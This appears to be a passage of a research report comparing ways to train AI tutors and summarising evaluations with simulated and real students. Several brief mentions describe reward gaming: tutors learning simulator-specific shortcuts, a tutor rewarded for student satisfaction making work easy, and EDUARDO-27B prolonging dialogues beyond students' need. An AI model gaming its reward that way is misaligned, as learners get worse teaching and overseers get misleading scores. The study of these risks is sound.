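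In Sherpa, 96 high school teachers compared pairs of replies to a student and judged that the trained tutor's taught better in 79.6% of the choices that weren't ties. Each student message asked outright for a particular kind of help, which favours a tutor trained to match requests. Each tutor also wrote only one reply per conversation, so the comparison could miss a tutor giving away the solution later in a dialogue.

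### Teaching data inside general training

EDUARDO and Sherpa both produce specialised tutors. Google wanted LearnLM to keep up with its general-purpose Gemini models, so it instead mixed teaching data into Gemini's own supervised training, reward model and reinforcement learning. According to *LearnLM* (2024), fine-tuning a finished model for each educational use can work for a while, but it is costly, and better base models keep coming out.

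The two kinds of data may conflict, because most conversations call for a prompt answer and a lesson often shouldn't contain one. Google therefore started every teaching conversation with a system instruction, a message from the developer that sets the rules for the chat. It described the kind of teaching that followed, with rules such as "do not give away the answer". Human raters judged how well replies followed the instruction, and a reward model learned from their judgements. The instructions had to be specific, because the language model learned to ignore vague ones, which didn't help it predict the reply. Supervised training on these conversations helped somewhat, and reinforcement learning helped much more.

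Google had education experts play learners in 49 scenarios and other experts compare the resulting conversations. The second group preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by an average preference strength of 31%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11%, and to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13%. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative because LearnLM is based on that model, so the difference comes from the changed training. The gain is modest, Google recruited the experts who judged it, and none of the models compared was a reasoning model.

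This approach teaches the model when not to solve the problem, but solving remains its default. That is sensible for a general assistant, since most people who paste in an equation want the solution. However, a student who types "help me with this" into an ordinary chat window, with no prior instruction, still gets the solution. EDUARDO changes the default, which a dedicated tutor needs but which would be a nuisance in a general assistant.

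### How far simulated students resemble real ones

Both recipes use language models that play students. The main worry is that a tutor learns what works on a particular model, and *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* lists simulator-specific shortcuts among the risks of this kind of training.

In the best direct comparison with real students, language models imitated them poorly. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, took nearly 2,000 online chats between human tutors and middle-school students, had models write the student's next message, and compared it with what the student actually wrote. GPT-4.1, with a prompt adapted from the 2025 tutor-training work, made the same kind of move as the real student, such as giving an answer, only 50% of the time. A small model trained on real students' messages did so 68% of the time. When the real student made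 a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake in 2% of cases and the trained model in 5%. A tutor model that practises on such simulated students therefore gets very little practice with the errors real students make.

Macina and colleagues avoid one version of this problem because their student, a language model, makes errors on problems it really can't solve instead of pretending to be confused. But they note that such a student lacks a human learner's working memory, feelings and typical misconceptions. It also doesn't get bored, and its instructions tell it to cooperate because the teacher has more experience.

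Human actors are not an easy substitute. *TeachLM* (2025) reports that when Google paid contractors to pose as students for an early version of LearnLM, the conversations were too noisy to train on. Real students' opinions would also be a poor reward. *The Effortless Trap* (2026) cites an experiment in which students in demanding, active classes learned more but thought they were learning less. A tutor rewarded for student satisfaction might well learn to make the work easy.

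Tests with simulated students not used in training suggest that these tutors don't depend on the quirks of one model. Sherpa's gains held up with other student models. *PEARL* (2026) trained a question-asking tutor by reinforcement learning and tested it with two simulated students from other research groups, and its scores rose by 11.0 and 14.9 points. These tests can't rule out that the tutors depend on quirks that language models share, and Xu and colleagues found that three student models from different companies all responded best to much the same teaching strategies.

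Training with a better simulated student seems to produce a better tutor. *StudentSim*, a Microsoft-led paper, trained simulators on the records of 60 individual learners in chess, English writing and maths. In chess, its simulators chose the real player's move 51% of the time, against 23% for GPT-5.4 imitating the same players. Human experts rated a chess tutor trained with StudentSim as more accurate and better at guiding than both a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and one with no reinforcement learning. This evidence is limited because the simulators learn how a student responds to advice from records in which the response is the correct move or answer, whether or not the real student would have found it, and because a language model wrote the advice for chess and maths.

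### Trials with students

Neither Macina's team nor Xu's tested its tutor with students, so the closest evidence comes from other systems. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths platform Eedi, reports a randomised trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a student got a question wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats the tutor was a person, and in others LearnLM drafted each message and a person approved, edited or replaced it.

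| Support after a mistake | Right on retrying the same question | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Students tutored by LearnLM and by humans performed almost equally well when they retried the same question. The difference was slightly larger on the next topic, where LearnLM had a 5.5-point advantage, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so there may be no real advantage. EDUARDO imitates this next-topic test by changing the problem and hiding the tutor's words. People also checked every message from LearnLM, and it was given the student's wrong answer and a description of the likely misconception, which a chatbot used at home would not have.

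The supervisors' edits are perhaps the most useful part for anyone designing a reward. They changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, and 44% of those changes were about pace. LearnLM kept asking questions after students had run out of patience. One tutor described a typical student reply as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

EDUARDO-27B may have the same fault. The untrained model ended 82% of its practice dialogues itself. The trained model ended only 53%, and the rest ran to the message limit. The simulated students never ask to leave, and the reward does not favour stopping once the student has understood.

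A larger trial suggests that gains in real classrooms may be small. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 American middle-school students to practise maths on a platform with or without AI support. Students with the AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. On a test one week later, the clearest gains came when the AI was part of a system that required students to master each skill before moving on, but these gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material the students had practised. The comparison group used the same software without AI, so the trial can't show whether a tutor trained not to give away solutions would do better than an ordinary model with a good prompt.
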